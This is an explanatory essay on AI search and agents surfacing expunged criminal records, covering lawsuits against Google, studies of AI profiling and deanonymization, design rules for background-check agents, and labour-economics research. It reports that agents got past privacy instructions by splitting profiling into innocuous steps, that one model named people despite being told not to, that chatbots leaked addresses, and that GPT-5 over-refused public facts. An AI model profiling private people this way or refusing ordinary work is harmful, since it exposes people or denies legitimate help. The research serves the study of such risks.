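A Munich court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, but it did not have to apply an American immunity, and the case involved false claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court's reasoning supports the first and third rows better than the second, which also covers an accurate answer, copied from an old news story, about an expunged arrest.

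An early defeat on Section 230 could be costly for Google. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, reports that the appeals court for California has rejected companies' argument that they can appeal such rulings before a case ends. If Judge DeMarchi decided that Section 230 did not cover AI Mode, Google would probably have to hand over evidence, and perhaps go through a trial, before it could appeal. That would give Google a reason to settle, which would help these survivors but leave the law unclear for everyone else.

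If Section 230 doesn't apply, the First Amendment might still protect Google. In *The Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department mistakenly left a rape victim's full name in a report in its press room. A newspaper printed the name, although Florida law and the paper's own policy forbade it. The Supreme Court overturned the damages she had won. It held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information only if the punishment serves an interest of the highest order. It also noted that the government could have protected her by keeping her name out of the report.

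The government also made the mistake with the Epstein files, which is a difficulty for the survivors. But the newspaper printed the name once, while AI Mode allegedly kept giving out Jane Doe 1's address weeks after she first complained to Google. The Court also objected that the Florida rule made a newspaper liable whether or not it knew it was doing wrong, and her complaints would help show that Google did know. Warnings alone may not be enough, since the newspaper won even though signs in the press room had warned reporters not to publish rape victims' names. But a private email address contributes much less to public debate about Epstein than the files as a whole, so a court could order Google to leave it out without stopping anyone from reading about the government's investigation.

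### *Starbuck v. Google*

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over false statements by its AI. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini models, spread false accusations of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. His suit says Google's AI portrayed him as "a child rapist" and as having an assault conviction that he does not have.

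On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case. She wrote that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law" and might eventually force the court to examine new questions about AI, but that ordinary defamation precedents were enough at this stage. The decision lets Starbuck try to prove his claims. It does not establish that AI developers are liable for whatever their models write, or settle how far Section 230 protects them.

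One of his theories is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and he says the chatbot told him so. Adams declined to rule this out before either side had gathered evidence, because the court did not yet know whether such a system could review and understand its own programming. Her caution was reasonable so early in a case, when a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. But the chatbot's statement is weak evidence, because a language model that wrongly describes a man's criminal history can also make up an account of its own design, particularly if his questions suggest one. Google's training records and internal messages would be far better evidence.

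Unlike someone with an erased record, Starbuck can publicly deny every accusation and sue without losing privacy. If Google's AI correctly described a person's expunged conviction, Google could defend a defamation claim by showing that the description was true. That person would have to rely on privacy law instead, and would probably have to ask the court for a pseudonym to avoid publicising the conviction.

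## AI agents that research a person, and whether they can respect an erasure

Google's AI Mode runs a batch of searches and answers within seconds, but an AI agent can work on the same question for hours. An agent is a language model that plans a task and carries it out itself, choosing each step based on the results of the last one. A user can ask it to research a person and come back later to a finished report. If an old newspaper page still describes someone's expunged conviction, an agent is much more likely to reach it than an employer who skims the first page of search results.

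### What agents found out about volunteers

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources that anyone can query online. About 140 people agreed to let it investigate them, according to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab. The agent started with a name and enough detail to tell the volunteer from others with the same name. It could use commercial databases but no closed government or company systems. An average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read theirs in full rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median guess was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work.

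The researchers also compared the agent with three professional investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour, on 88 questions about seven volunteers' families, relationships and homes. The investigators could use their usual tools, including AI. They got 55 percent right after about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78 percent for $70. At 55 percent accuracy, looking into 50 job applicants would cost $14,200 with investigators and $800 with the agent, so an employer unwilling to pay for investigators might well use the agent. The comparison somewhat favours the agent because the investigators could not interview anyone or visit any place. The sample of seven people is also small.

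An AI agent worked out one volunteer's home address, which the volunteer believed was not online, and found evidence of another volunteer's affair. An old conviction is often easier to find than either, because a news story prints it next to the person's name.

Other researchers have built cheaper agents. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent only a person's name and an employer or university. They first tested it on 30 computer scientists, who tend to have a lot of information online. The best version found about 96 facts per person, 93 percent correct, for less than $3. Three doctoral students who did the same job by hand found about 15 facts per person, all correct. In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds confirmed 92 percent of the facts the agent found about them. The study's 17 categories of information did not include criminal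 records.

Removing a name from a page may not be enough to hide the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the names and links, and asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had never tried to hide, so they were easier to identify than most anonymous people. Still, a newspaper that takes a name out of an old crime story may leave in the person's age, street and job, and an agent could use those details in the same way.

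### Errors in the dossiers

Almost 97 percent of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3 percent of the statements were false. These figures are compatible because a long dossier contains many statements. If each has a 3 percent chance of being false, a dossier with 115 statements has a 97 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹¹⁵).

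In one dossier, the agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of the volunteer's sister. Another wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating achievements, an accusation the volunteer said could end a career. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, reports that 13 percent of the false statements could have caused serious harm.

An employer reading such a dossier would have trouble spotting the false 3 percent, because the true statements around it make it more believable. Lageson and Stewart found in New Jersey that private background checks also attribute strangers' crimes to people, but those reports are short lists that an applicant can check line by line. Checking a 12,800-word dossier would take an applicant much longer, and the employer might never show it to them.

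### Whether models withhold what they can find

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI agents find and report people's erased records. Researchers have tested whether models withhold other kinds of personal information, usually when instructed to.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how often commercial chatbots refused to profile someone. Without web search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70 percent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder 97 percent. With web search on, with or without reasoning, neither refused at all. Google's "deep research" product, which runs longer investigations, refused every request. But the researchers' own agent, running on the same Gemini model, refused only 3 percent of the time, so Google's product probably had a safeguard that the model itself lacked.

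The researchers then added a standing instruction that forbade the models to identify or profile private individuals, but it had almost no effect. Across four models and four stages of the work, the only refusals came from GPT-4o, which refused about 7 percent of the time at one stage. This is probably because the agent splits the job into small steps. A model that refuses to write a profile of someone may still agree to rate how relevant a search result is or copy facts from a page, since either task looks like ordinary office work.

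*AgentDoxx* (2026) tested a similar instruction on 143 anonymised transcripts. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model with web search, was told not to identify anyone but still gave a name in 135 cases. The right name appeared in its search results in only 29 percent of cases, so many of the names were probably wrong guesses. An agent that ignores an instruction like this could reveal one person's erased record and attribute another person's to a stranger.

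A blanket ban on sharing also fails because some disclosures are proper. Many researchers use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing in ways that fit its context. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) describes each flow by its sender, its subject, its recipient, the type of information and the condition under which it passes. In one scenario, a buyer has ordered something that needs a delivery address, but the person asking for the address works in the shop's marketing department. In another, someone who works for a courier firm asks for it during a chat about laptops. The model should withhold the address in both cases, but share it when someone entitled to it needs it for a delivery. A model that always refuses gets a perfect score on the first two scenarios and zero on the delivery.

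An erased conviction fits this scheme well because the right to see it can depend on the recipient. A police department checking a recruit may be entitled to see a conviction when a warehouse checking the same person for a packing job is not.

*Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filtering rules can't protect privacy in such cases, and that an agent has to reason about how much information a purpose requires. This is persuasive for a home address, since few laws specify who should get one, but less so for an erased record, because a court or legislature has already decided who may see it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, warns that its labels of proper and improper disclosure may vary across cultures. A test of erased records would have firmer labels because it could base them on court orders.

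### An applicant with an expunged burglary

In a hypothetical design problem, an American court convicted Ray Dunmore of burglary in 2012 and expunged the conviction in 2021. A local newspaper's story about the conviction is still online. Dunmore applies for a warehouse job in 2026, and the employer asks an AI agent to check his background. The agent should report any conviction still on the public record, but it must not report or hint at the burglary.

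If a screening company sells the agent's report, federal background-check law also applies. The technical problem is the same when an employer runs a general-purpose agent itself.

### Rule one: check a register of erased records

The agent could look up every applicant in a national register of people with erased records and leave out whatever the register lists. This would work even if the newspaper never changed its story. But the register, like Virginia's sealing notices, would reveal whose records the courts had closed.

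The register's operator could hash the entries, as California does for deletion requests, so that the register contained codes instead of names. The agent would turn "Ray Dunmore, 14 March 1988" into a code and look for a match. But an employer could do the same. It knows Dunmore's name and often has his birth date from the application form, and with both it needs only one attempt.

If the employer doesn't know the birth date, it can try every possible one. A century has about 36,500 dates, and a laptop that computes a million codes a second would get through them in less than a twentieth of a second. If the operator chose a deliberately slow method that takes one second per code, trying them all would take about ten hours. But if Dunmore's CV showed when he left school, the employer could narrow his birth to two years and finish in about twelve minutes.

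Adding more detail to a register would not help much. Lermen and colleagues cite research by Latanya Sweeney showing that postal code, birth date and sex together single out 87 percent of Americans, so a register might add postal codes to avoid confusing people with the same name. But with about 40,000 codes, the laptop could try every combination of date and code in some 24 minutes. Most employers already have an applicant's address, so they would not need to guess the code.

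The operator could also keep the register on a government server and answer one query at a time. That would stop anyone from copying it, and the operator could limit access to licensed companies. But whenever the server confirmed that someone had an erased record, the agent's owner would still learn what the court had ordered officials not to reveal. Encryption could hide the query from the server, but the owner would still see the answer.

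A safer server would answer questions about cases instead of people. The agent would send the number of a burglary case from 2012 and ask whether that case was open to the public. The server would give the same "no" for an expunged case, a mistyped number and a case that never existed. Many courts' online dockets already do something close to this.

### Rule two: report only what the court still shows

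Under the second rule, the agent reports a case only if the court's docket shows it on the day of the check, so nobody has to compile a list of erased records. Dunmore's burglary has disappeared from the docket, so the agent leaves it out, as it would a rumour.

The rule depends on courts removing closed cases from public view. Wisconsin's online court records do not include sealed cases, according to *WCLD* (2023), a dataset paper that draws on them. The rule also depends on checking the live docket, since a saved copy goes out of date. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), which trained models on court cases, did not publish its court records because a fixed copy could not follow later expungement orders and would permanently bring back records that defendants had a right to remove. It released invented records in the same format instead.

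**Offline courts.** If the county's website is down on the day of the check, the agent can't confirm any case, so it must report none, and the employer may miss a conviction that is still public. The agent can tell the employer that the site was down, as long as it would say so for every applicant. If it consulted the docket only after finding a news story, the employer would learn from the message "court records unavailable" that a story existed. The agent should therefore search the docket before it opens any other page. For a county with no online docket, it should say that it can't check there.

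A failed search can also look like an erased case. *MExAS* (2026) tested agents on finding every matching item in a large collection of documents. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex found only 63 to 70 percent, while those built on Anthropic's Claude found more but cost much more to run. In *LegalWebAgent* (2025), a test on legal websites, none of three models could find one particular Canadian case. If an agent missed open convictions as often as the Codex agents missed documents, the employer would not learn of roughly one in three. Searching a docket by name is easier, though, and an ordinary program can do it without a language model. Missed cases also harm the employer rather than the applicant, so a developer worried about erased records might accept them.

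**Shared names.** Suppose the applicant, Ray Dunmore, shares his name with a man three years older whose 2014 burglary conviction in the same county is still public. The agent has a newspaper story about the applicant and a docket entry about the other man. If it matches them by name and offence, it will tell the employer that court records confirm the burglary, revealing the applicant's erased conviction and attributing a stranger's to him as well.

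To prevent this, the agent should compare the docket's birth date with the one on the application, and take every fact about the case from the docket. When a docket gives only a name or a birth year, the agent should leave the case out and suggest an official fingerprint check, if the job allows one.

**News stories.** After reading the newspaper page, the agent can reveal Dunmore's past without mentioning the burglary. It might link to the page among its sources, say that he "rebuilt his career" after 2012, or remark that it left something out.

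Telling the model to keep quiet is a weak safeguard against this. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write stories. A guesser who read the stories and chose between two options was right 78 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model was told to avoid every association with the word, it overcorrected, and the guesser was right only 25 percent of the time. Anyone who noticed this pattern could reverse the guesses and be right 75 percent of the time, but it was harder to exploit in practice. A guesser told to look for suspicious gaps was right about 60 percent of the time for this model and did worse than chance for several others.

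The developer can avoid the problem by splitting the work. One program would search the docket and pass on the cases that match the applicant. The model that writes the report would see only those cases and not the newspaper page, so it couldn't leak the story. It would also miss news unrelated to courts, such as an award or a business failure. The developer could have a separate model screen general news and drop any page that mentions a crime, but a page saying that Dunmore "was away for two years" might get through.

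An agent following this rule would still report some erased records, such as sealed cases that have stayed on the Pennsylvania courts' own website by mistake. The rule also fails in Britain, where spent convictions stay in the courts' files. An agent there would have to work out from the sentence and its date whether the conviction was spent.

### Rule three: refuse every question about a criminal history

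The third and simplest rule is that the agent declines to discuss any private person's criminal history, whether or not it could find one.

An AI agent that refuses requests about people with erased records has to refuse them for everyone. If it refused only for people with erased records, an employer could infer from a refusal that the applicant had one. Adding some random refusals would not fix this. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have erased records, and that the agent refuses for all of them and for a random tenth of the other 900. Then 100 of its 190 refusals would be for people with erased records, so an employer who got a refusal could raise their estimate that the applicant had one from 10 percent to 53 percent. The employer would learn nothing about this from a refusal only if the agent refused equally often for both groups.

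A developer would also have to apply the rule to general requests. An employer could ask for "everything about Ray Dunmore" without mentioning crime, or ask the agent to summarise the newspaper page. Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that instructions fail easily when someone breaks a request into steps.

| Applicant's situation | Register | Current docket | Refuse for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
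| Conviction still public | Agent reports it | Agent reports it if the search works | Agent reports nothing |
| Erased conviction in an old news story | Agent withholds it, but others can look him up in the register | Agent withholds it if it never passes the story on | Agent reports nothing |
| Erased conviction still on the court's website by mistake | Agent withholds it | Agent reports it | Agent reports nothing |

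People with good reasons to ask would lose information under the third rule. A woman may want to know whether a former partner with a conviction for violence has been in court again. A tenant may want to check a landlord, and a reporter may want to check whether police keep arresting people whom prosecutors never charge. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, published an account by a BBC Eye team that used AI agents to study social media posts from Russia's nationalist vigilante movement. Many vigilantes are private people, and the purpose of such an investigation is to ask about their crimes.

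The line between private and public people is also hard to draw. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined to answer questions such as which institution a researcher belonged to, even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure. The test counted each refusal as a mistake, and on some benchmarks GPT-5 scored below much smaller models.

People with erased records would lose a useful tool too. Dunmore may want an agent to find all the pages that still mention his burglary so that he can ask the publishers to remove them. Chen and colleagues used their profiling results to help volunteers send erasure requests, and the publishers took down both the original pages and copies of them. Similar help would spare Dunmore much of the work of finding leftover copies. A developer could let people search for information about themselves, but it would first have to verify their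 identity, since an employer could claim to be Dunmore.

The docket rule seems the best of the three for an agent that works for employers, wherever courts keep a current online docket. It lets employers see the convictions the law allows them to see, and it errs mainly by reporting too little. Refusing everyone makes more sense for a general chatbot, which usually can't tell who is asking or why. An employer the chatbot refuses can still order a regulated background check.

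### What developers' policies say about private people

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, is closest to the third rule. Its 2025 versions told models not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online, but were less strict about facts concerning public figures. The model still has to judge whether a conviction printed in a newspaper is private. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and lists privacy and access to information among the values Claude should weigh.

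Some tests suggest that leading chatbots withhold personal information. When EPIC asked several of them for "someone's home address", Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all refused, at least at first, though the question named nobody, so there was no address to find. Futurism, a technology news site, tested chatbots with real names. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined to give addresses, while Grok offered a location for nearly every private person it was asked about. For ten of the 33 names, Grok immediately gave a correct current address, according to the passage quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. An employer whose chatbot refuses to discuss Dunmore can therefore try a different one.

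A chatbot that usually refuses to share personal information may not refuse every time. A Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for the reporter's own phone number and received one that had been correct for many years, apparently from a PDF of a public-records request. ChatGPT had no obvious way to know that the number belonged to the person asking.

Social media companies that build AI search into their services are less cautious. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of major platforms and gave each platform's AI ten usernames to profile, and only WeChat's and Reddit's declined. About half of the platforms openly use people's posts to inform AI answers. In one reported Chinese case, an AI application allegedly still showed a person's social media ID after the post containing it was gone. The researchers reported the problem to the platforms that allowed profiling, and only Feishu, a Chinese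 office app, indicated that it planned to act.

Developers of many AI agents publish little that would allow a comparison. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which most had this gap. An employer choosing a hiring agent may have no way to learn how it treats a case that no longer appears on the docket.

In a survey of Paleka and colleagues' volunteers, 42 percent thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14 percent thought that they should usually help, and the remaining 44 percent chose neither. The researchers want AI companies to test models for intrusive investigations of ordinary people before release, as companies already do for cyberattacks.

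Such a test could include erased records without exposing anyone. A developer could invent an applicant, put a newspaper story about his conviction on a private test copy of the web, and remove the case from a simulated docket. The developer would then ask the agent for a background check, and someone else would read the report and guess whether the applicant had been convicted. If that person guessed better than chance over many trials, the agent would be leaking the record, even if no report mentioned it.

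## What people lose when an erased record comes back

Ray Dunmore may lose the warehouse job if an AI agent tells the employer about his expunged burglary. Nobody has measured what people lose overall when erased records resurface, but economists have measured how much better people do at work after the law clears their records, which is roughly the opposite. Their results conflict. In Michigan, wages rose by more than a fifth after expungement, which suggests that a resurfaced record can greatly reduce a person's earnings. Later studies found almost no gain for the average person, which could mean that old records matter little, that the law clears them too late, or that employers find them anyway.

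### Wages and reoffending in Michigan

In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Harvard Law Review, 2020), J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr linked Michigan's criminal histories to the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. This let them follow people before and after an expungement and compare them with people who had not cleared their records. At the time, Michigan generally allowed expungement only for people with very few convictions, who had to wait at least five years and then persuade a judge.

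Only 6.5 percent of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. Within a year of the expungement, their wages were more than 22 percent above what their earlier earnings and the state's economy would have predicted. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs and from people with little work finding steadier or better-paid jobs.

They were also rarely arrested or convicted again. Within five years of the expungement, 7.1 percent had been arrested, 4.2 percent had been convicted of any crime, and 0.6 percent had been convicted of a violent crime. Prescott and Starr concluded that these rates compared favourably with those of Michigan's general population.

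The wage figure could be too high because people choose when to apply. Someone who has been out of work for two years has little reason to get fingerprinted and attend a hearing until they want a job. They may apply in the same month that they finish a training course or find childcare, and their wages would then rise even if the judge refused. Comparing people with their own past accounts for lasting differences such as education, but not for changes that coincide with the expungement.

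A few applicants who were already about to take better-paying jobs could produce the whole effect. Suppose 100 applicants earn an average of $6,000 a year. If ten of them were about to take jobs paying $13,200 more, the group's average would rise by $1,320, or 22 percent, even if no court had cleared their records.

### Evidence from California on who applies

In 2014 California voters passed Proposition 47, which let people have some felony convictions, such as drug possession, reduced to misdemeanors. Some people requested reductions themselves, but the San Joaquin County public defender also obtained thousands without involving the defendants, handling many of the cases in an order based on the first letter of the surname, according to the Cato Institute (2024). Because a person's surname is unrelated to whether they are about to look for work, comparing people early and late in the alphabet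 isolates the effect of the reduction.

*Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) found that employment improved among people who had probably asked for their convictions to be reduced, but not among the larger group whose records the public defender had changed without being asked. The researchers also notified a random subset of the larger group, in case people had failed to benefit because they didn't know about the change, but the notices made no difference.

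The people who asked for a reduction had earned less beforehand than the others, $6,003 a year against $7,920, and were already moving into work before the reduction, according to the Cato Institute's *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*. That pattern would inflate a before-and-after comparison, but the Michigan gain could still be real. A misdemeanor is still a criminal record, and a clean record may most help people who are ready to work.

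### Clearing records without an application

The same economists then studied laws that hide a record completely, again choosing ones that work without anyone having to apply. In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), Agan, Garin and colleagues linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas, to federal tax records.

Agan, Garin and colleagues (2025) first checked that people lose work after a criminal charge. In their updated appendix, 76.8 percent of people had wages two years before a first misdemeanor charge that did not lead to a conviction, and 71.6 percent had wages five years after it, adjusting for age and the economy. For people with a first felony conviction, the share fell from 69.0 to 58.7 percent, and average annual wages fell from about $9,400 to $5,800. Addiction or illness may explain some of these declines, since either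 can lead to both an arrest and a lost job.

Agan and colleagues' main test used the federal seven-year limit on reporting cases without a conviction. If someone's only charge was dismissed, it drops off their report on a known date, leaving the report clean. The firms seem to obey the rule. In data on more than 11 million charges from one large firm, the team found no case more than seven years old that lacked a conviction.

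If employers had been rejecting people because of these reports, employment should jump in year seven. But people also recover gradually after a charge, so the researchers subtracted the existing trend:

jump = β₇ + 2 × β₄

Here β₄ and β₇ are the employment rates four and seven years after the charge, each measured relative to year five. Suppose β₄ is −0.4, meaning employment rose 0.4 points from year four to year five. At that pace, it would be 0.8 points above the year-five level by year seven. If β₇ is 0.8, the jump is zero and the clean report added nothing. If β₇ is 2.8, the jump is 2 points.

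The researchers found no detectable jump after either misdemeanor or felony charges. Maryland's rules also keep most convictions off reports after seven years, and employment there followed much the same path as in states where firms keep reporting them.

They also examined Pennsylvania's automatic sealing, which began in June 2019. At first the state did not seal cases for people who owed court fines, so the researchers compared people whose dismissed charges it had sealed with people who still owed money. Outside Philadelphia, sealing raised the share of young adults with any wages by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. The true effect was probably between a loss of 0.2 points and a gain of 1 point, in a group where 82 percent already had wages. The pandemic began during this period and affected both groups, but it may have hidden gains that would appear in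 a normal job market.

By contrast, the share of people working for online platforms, mainly ride-hailing apps, rose by 0.4 percentage points in the year after the seven-year mark, more than doubling from a base of 0.3 percent. These companies check everyone's record but usually don't care about gaps in a CV. The increase came mostly from people with convictions and was similar in states with no seven-year limit on reporting them, which suggests that the companies apply a seven-year rule of their own.

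Studies of other automatic schemes agree fairly well on employment. A U.S. Department of Labor review of a four-state study reports no statistically significant effect. In New Zealand, which conceals some old convictions after seven years, another team found no change in employment, although the wages of people with jobs rose by about 2 percent. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026) credits record-sealing laws with better employment outcomes, but this claim fits studies of people who applied for sealing better than studies of automatic sealing.

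The Clean Slate Initiative helped fund the tax-record study, so the result went against a funder's interests. In its response, *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records*, the Initiative stresses that the Pennsylvania analysis covered only cases without a conviction, under an early version of the law. That is a fair caveat about the Pennsylvania result, but the Maryland analysis included convictions.

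### How employers react to a record they can see

Researchers can test employers by sending them matched job applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a record. In the best-known of these audit studies, published in 2003, the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, and one man in each pair reported a drug felony. Employers called back 34 percent of the white applicants without a record and 17 percent of those with one. For Black applicants the figures were 14 and 5 percent, so white men who reported a felony were called back more often than Black men with no record.

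In a later experiment, Starr and the economist Amanda Agan sent about 15,000 online job applications in New Jersey and New York City and found that a felony conviction reduced callbacks by 37 percent. A 2014 study by Uggen and others found that even a misdemeanor arrest that had not led to a conviction reduced callbacks by four percentage points, a relative drop of 10 to 14 percent.

Many of these records were recent, and employers seem to care less as a record ages. Agan and colleagues described a well-qualified candidate to 505 people with hiring experience and told them that a background check had turned up a charge from one to ten years earlier. Half said they would not hire someone charged with misdemeanor drug possession in the previous year, even without a conviction, and 62 percent said the same for theft. When the record was seven years old, 15 to 25 percent said they would reject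 someone for a charge without a conviction, depending on the charge, and 15 to 35 percent for a conviction.

In a 2023 study, Cullen and others asked businesses that use an online labour platform whether they would take workers with a criminal record, and only 39 percent were willing. The businesses had a stake in answering honestly, since what people say in a survey may differ from what they do.

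Researchers have run similar experiments on housing. Agan and colleagues cite Evans and Porter (2015) and Leasure and Martin (2017) as evidence that a record can make it harder to rent a home.

### Why clearing an old record may change so little

Agan and colleagues think that most of the damage happens early. Someone who loses a job after an arrest may spend a year out of work and then take temporary jobs, and later employers see a weak CV even when they can't see the arrest. Clearing the record did help in ride-hailing, where a weak CV matters little, which supports this explanation. Research on medical debt found a similar pattern. Cancelling debt more than a year after patients incurred it had no measurable effect on their finances or mental health, but cancelling it before they left the hospital led them to use more healthcare.

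If early damage is the cause, faster clearing should help more. In Pennsylvania, even sealing the most recent charges, which were about 18 months old, showed no general gain in employment. The 2025 appendix contains a hint that speed matters for Black defendants. The estimated effect on having any wages, extrapolated to a charge sealed immediately, was 2.7 percentage points, but the standard error was 1.5, so this could easily be chance.

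Another explanation is that employers overlook old records. That would fit the survey answers, but it can't explain years of low employment unless something else, such as a damaged CV, also contributes.

A third possibility is that employers find surviving copies of cleared records online. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that this could undo the clearing, but they doubt that it explains much, because a large majority of employers would have to make costly searches. The figures on reappearing records support their view. Suppose that truly hiding a record raises employment by 5 percentage points. If three in ten records stay visible, roughly what Chien's data on Pennsylvania background checks imply, the average gain would still be 3.5 points, which the Pennsylvania test would easily have detected. For the gain to fall below 1 point, employers would have to see the records of more than four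 in five people.

That calculation is based on formal background checks, and nobody has counted how often employers also search the web. An experiment could show which explanation is right, since they predict different results.

| Experiment | Copies undo the clearing | Damage comes early | Employers ignore old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a random half of people with sealed records to remove leftover copies | Their employment rises | No change | No change |
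| Seal some dismissed charges at once and others two years later, by lottery | Little gain for either group | Gain for the quick group | Gain for the quick group |
| Send applications that differ only in a seven-year-old record | The record reduces callbacks | Little difference; a gap in the CV matters more | No difference |

Employers could also learn about a record by asking the applicant. "Ban-the-box" laws, named after the tick-box on application forms, make them wait until late in the hiring process to ask. Clean background reports still brought no gain in New Jersey after its law took effect in 2015, so questions on application forms probably don't explain the result. Research on these laws is mixed. *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026) reviews it, including a Massachusetts study in which employment and earnings fell after the state adopted such a law.

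### Harms that wage records miss

Tax data don't record whether a landlord turned someone down, or whether a person stayed in a bad flat because they expected to be turned down. The renters in The Markup's investigation alleged that they had lost homes over expunged cases. Even if the next landlord accepts them, a rejected applicant can lose an application fee and spend weeks searching. Such a refusal may have no effect on employment.

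A resurfaced record can also make an honest person look like a liar. Jane Roe's order, like the one in New Jersey, lets her answer as if the arrest had never happened. When a job application asks whether police have ever arrested her, she lawfully ticks "no". If the employer's chatbot finds the 2019 newspaper story, the employer sees an arrest for shoplifting and what looks like a false answer given that week. A manager who would have overlooked the shoplifting may still hold the answer against her. Many employers treat a false statement on an application as grounds for dismissal, even years later.

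Roe has no good option. If she ticks "yes", she gives up the protection the judge granted her. If she ticks "no" and someone challenges her, she has to show the expungement order, which confirms the arrest. If the employer never mentions the record, she can't explain it. No study has counted how often this happens, because the people affected rarely learn why they lost the job.

People may also give up on finding work or clearing their records. Agan and colleagues list discouragement and reduced job searching among the lasting effects of a charge. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* describes a study in the Law & Society Review for which researchers interviewed 105 people eligible for sealing in four states. Participants said that cost, legal complexity and uncertainty had kept them from applying to seal their records. Uncertainty can continue after a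 record is cleared. Many people in the Detroit survey could not tell whether their expunged convictions had resurfaced, and someone who suspects that an old conviction will come up may not apply for a better job.

Exposure can also lead strangers to harass people. Survivors of Epstein's abuse allege that they faced threats and harassment after their details came out, though those details came from government files about someone else's crimes.

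The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research* (2026) estimates that Americans with arrest or conviction records earn $440 billion a year less in total than similar people without records. Spread across the 70 to 100 million adults with records, that is between $4,400 and $6,300 each. Part of the gap may come from differences in health, schooling or neighbourhood, so the estimate does not show how much sealing records would recover or how much a leaked record would cost someone.

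### The case for letting employers and neighbours know

Employers have reasons to want this information. A care agency sends staff alone into the homes of frail people, and a shop may not want to put someone with a recent theft conviction at the till. Someone harmed by an employee may sue the employer for careless hiring. The businesses that Cullen and others studied had such risks in mind, and a law that hides records makes employers bear a risk they cannot see.

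Hiding records can also hurt people who have none. Agan and Starr sent job applications before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the criminal-record question, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more after. Some employers probably guessed from race once they could no longer ask about records. If so, an accurate answer from an AI system could protect a Black applicant with no record from a prejudiced guess.

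A recent criminal record predicts reoffending much better than an old one. In the Bexar County data, a recent charge, even without a conviction, strongly predicted another criminal case within five years. But six years after their last case, people who had been charged or convicted were no more likely to commit a crime than a random member of the population. An employer who uses an AI system to find a ten-year-old conviction therefore learns very little about whether the applicant will reoffend.

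A Michigan firm that rejected 100 people with expunged convictions would turn away about 96 who would not be convicted of anything in the next five years. About four would be, fewer than one of them for violence. People with expunged convictions are not typical of everyone with a record, since they had stayed out of trouble for years, chosen to apply and convinced a judge. The figures support the expungement system that Michigan had, but are weaker evidence for automatic sealing soon after a case ends.

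If Agan and colleagues are right about early damage, sealing helps people most when it comes quickly, which is also when a record is most predictive for an employer. For convictions, a legislature has to choose between sealing records early and letting employers see them while they are most predictive. For charges that prosecutors dropped, it also has to consider that an employer who rejects an applicant because of them is punishing someone whom no court found guilty.

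None of this does much to justify accidental disclosure. Sealing laws usually still allow some access to records for the highest-risk jobs, while a chatbot gives an old newspaper story to a nursing home and a curious neighbour alike.

### What cheaper searches could change

The tax data behind the evidence on wages end in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Agan and colleagues argued that few employers would search for leftover copies of erased records because such searches were costly. In their survey, only 4 percent of the people who knew how their firm ran background checks said that it did them itself, and most firms used regulated companies that leave out old dismissals.

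Paleka and colleagues compared their agent with professional investigators and found that searching is now much cheaper, although the comparison did not cover criminal records. The claim that more employers will therefore look for old records is an inference, and so is any estimate of the harm.

The survey allows a rough estimate of the job offers lost by someone like Roe, who has a seven-year-old arrest and no conviction. If one in five hiring managers who saw the arrest would reject her, and 4 percent of employers see it, she loses fewer than one offer in a hundred. If half of employers run an AI search that finds it, she loses one in ten. The one-in-five figure is within the range that hiring managers gave, but the "half" is invented.

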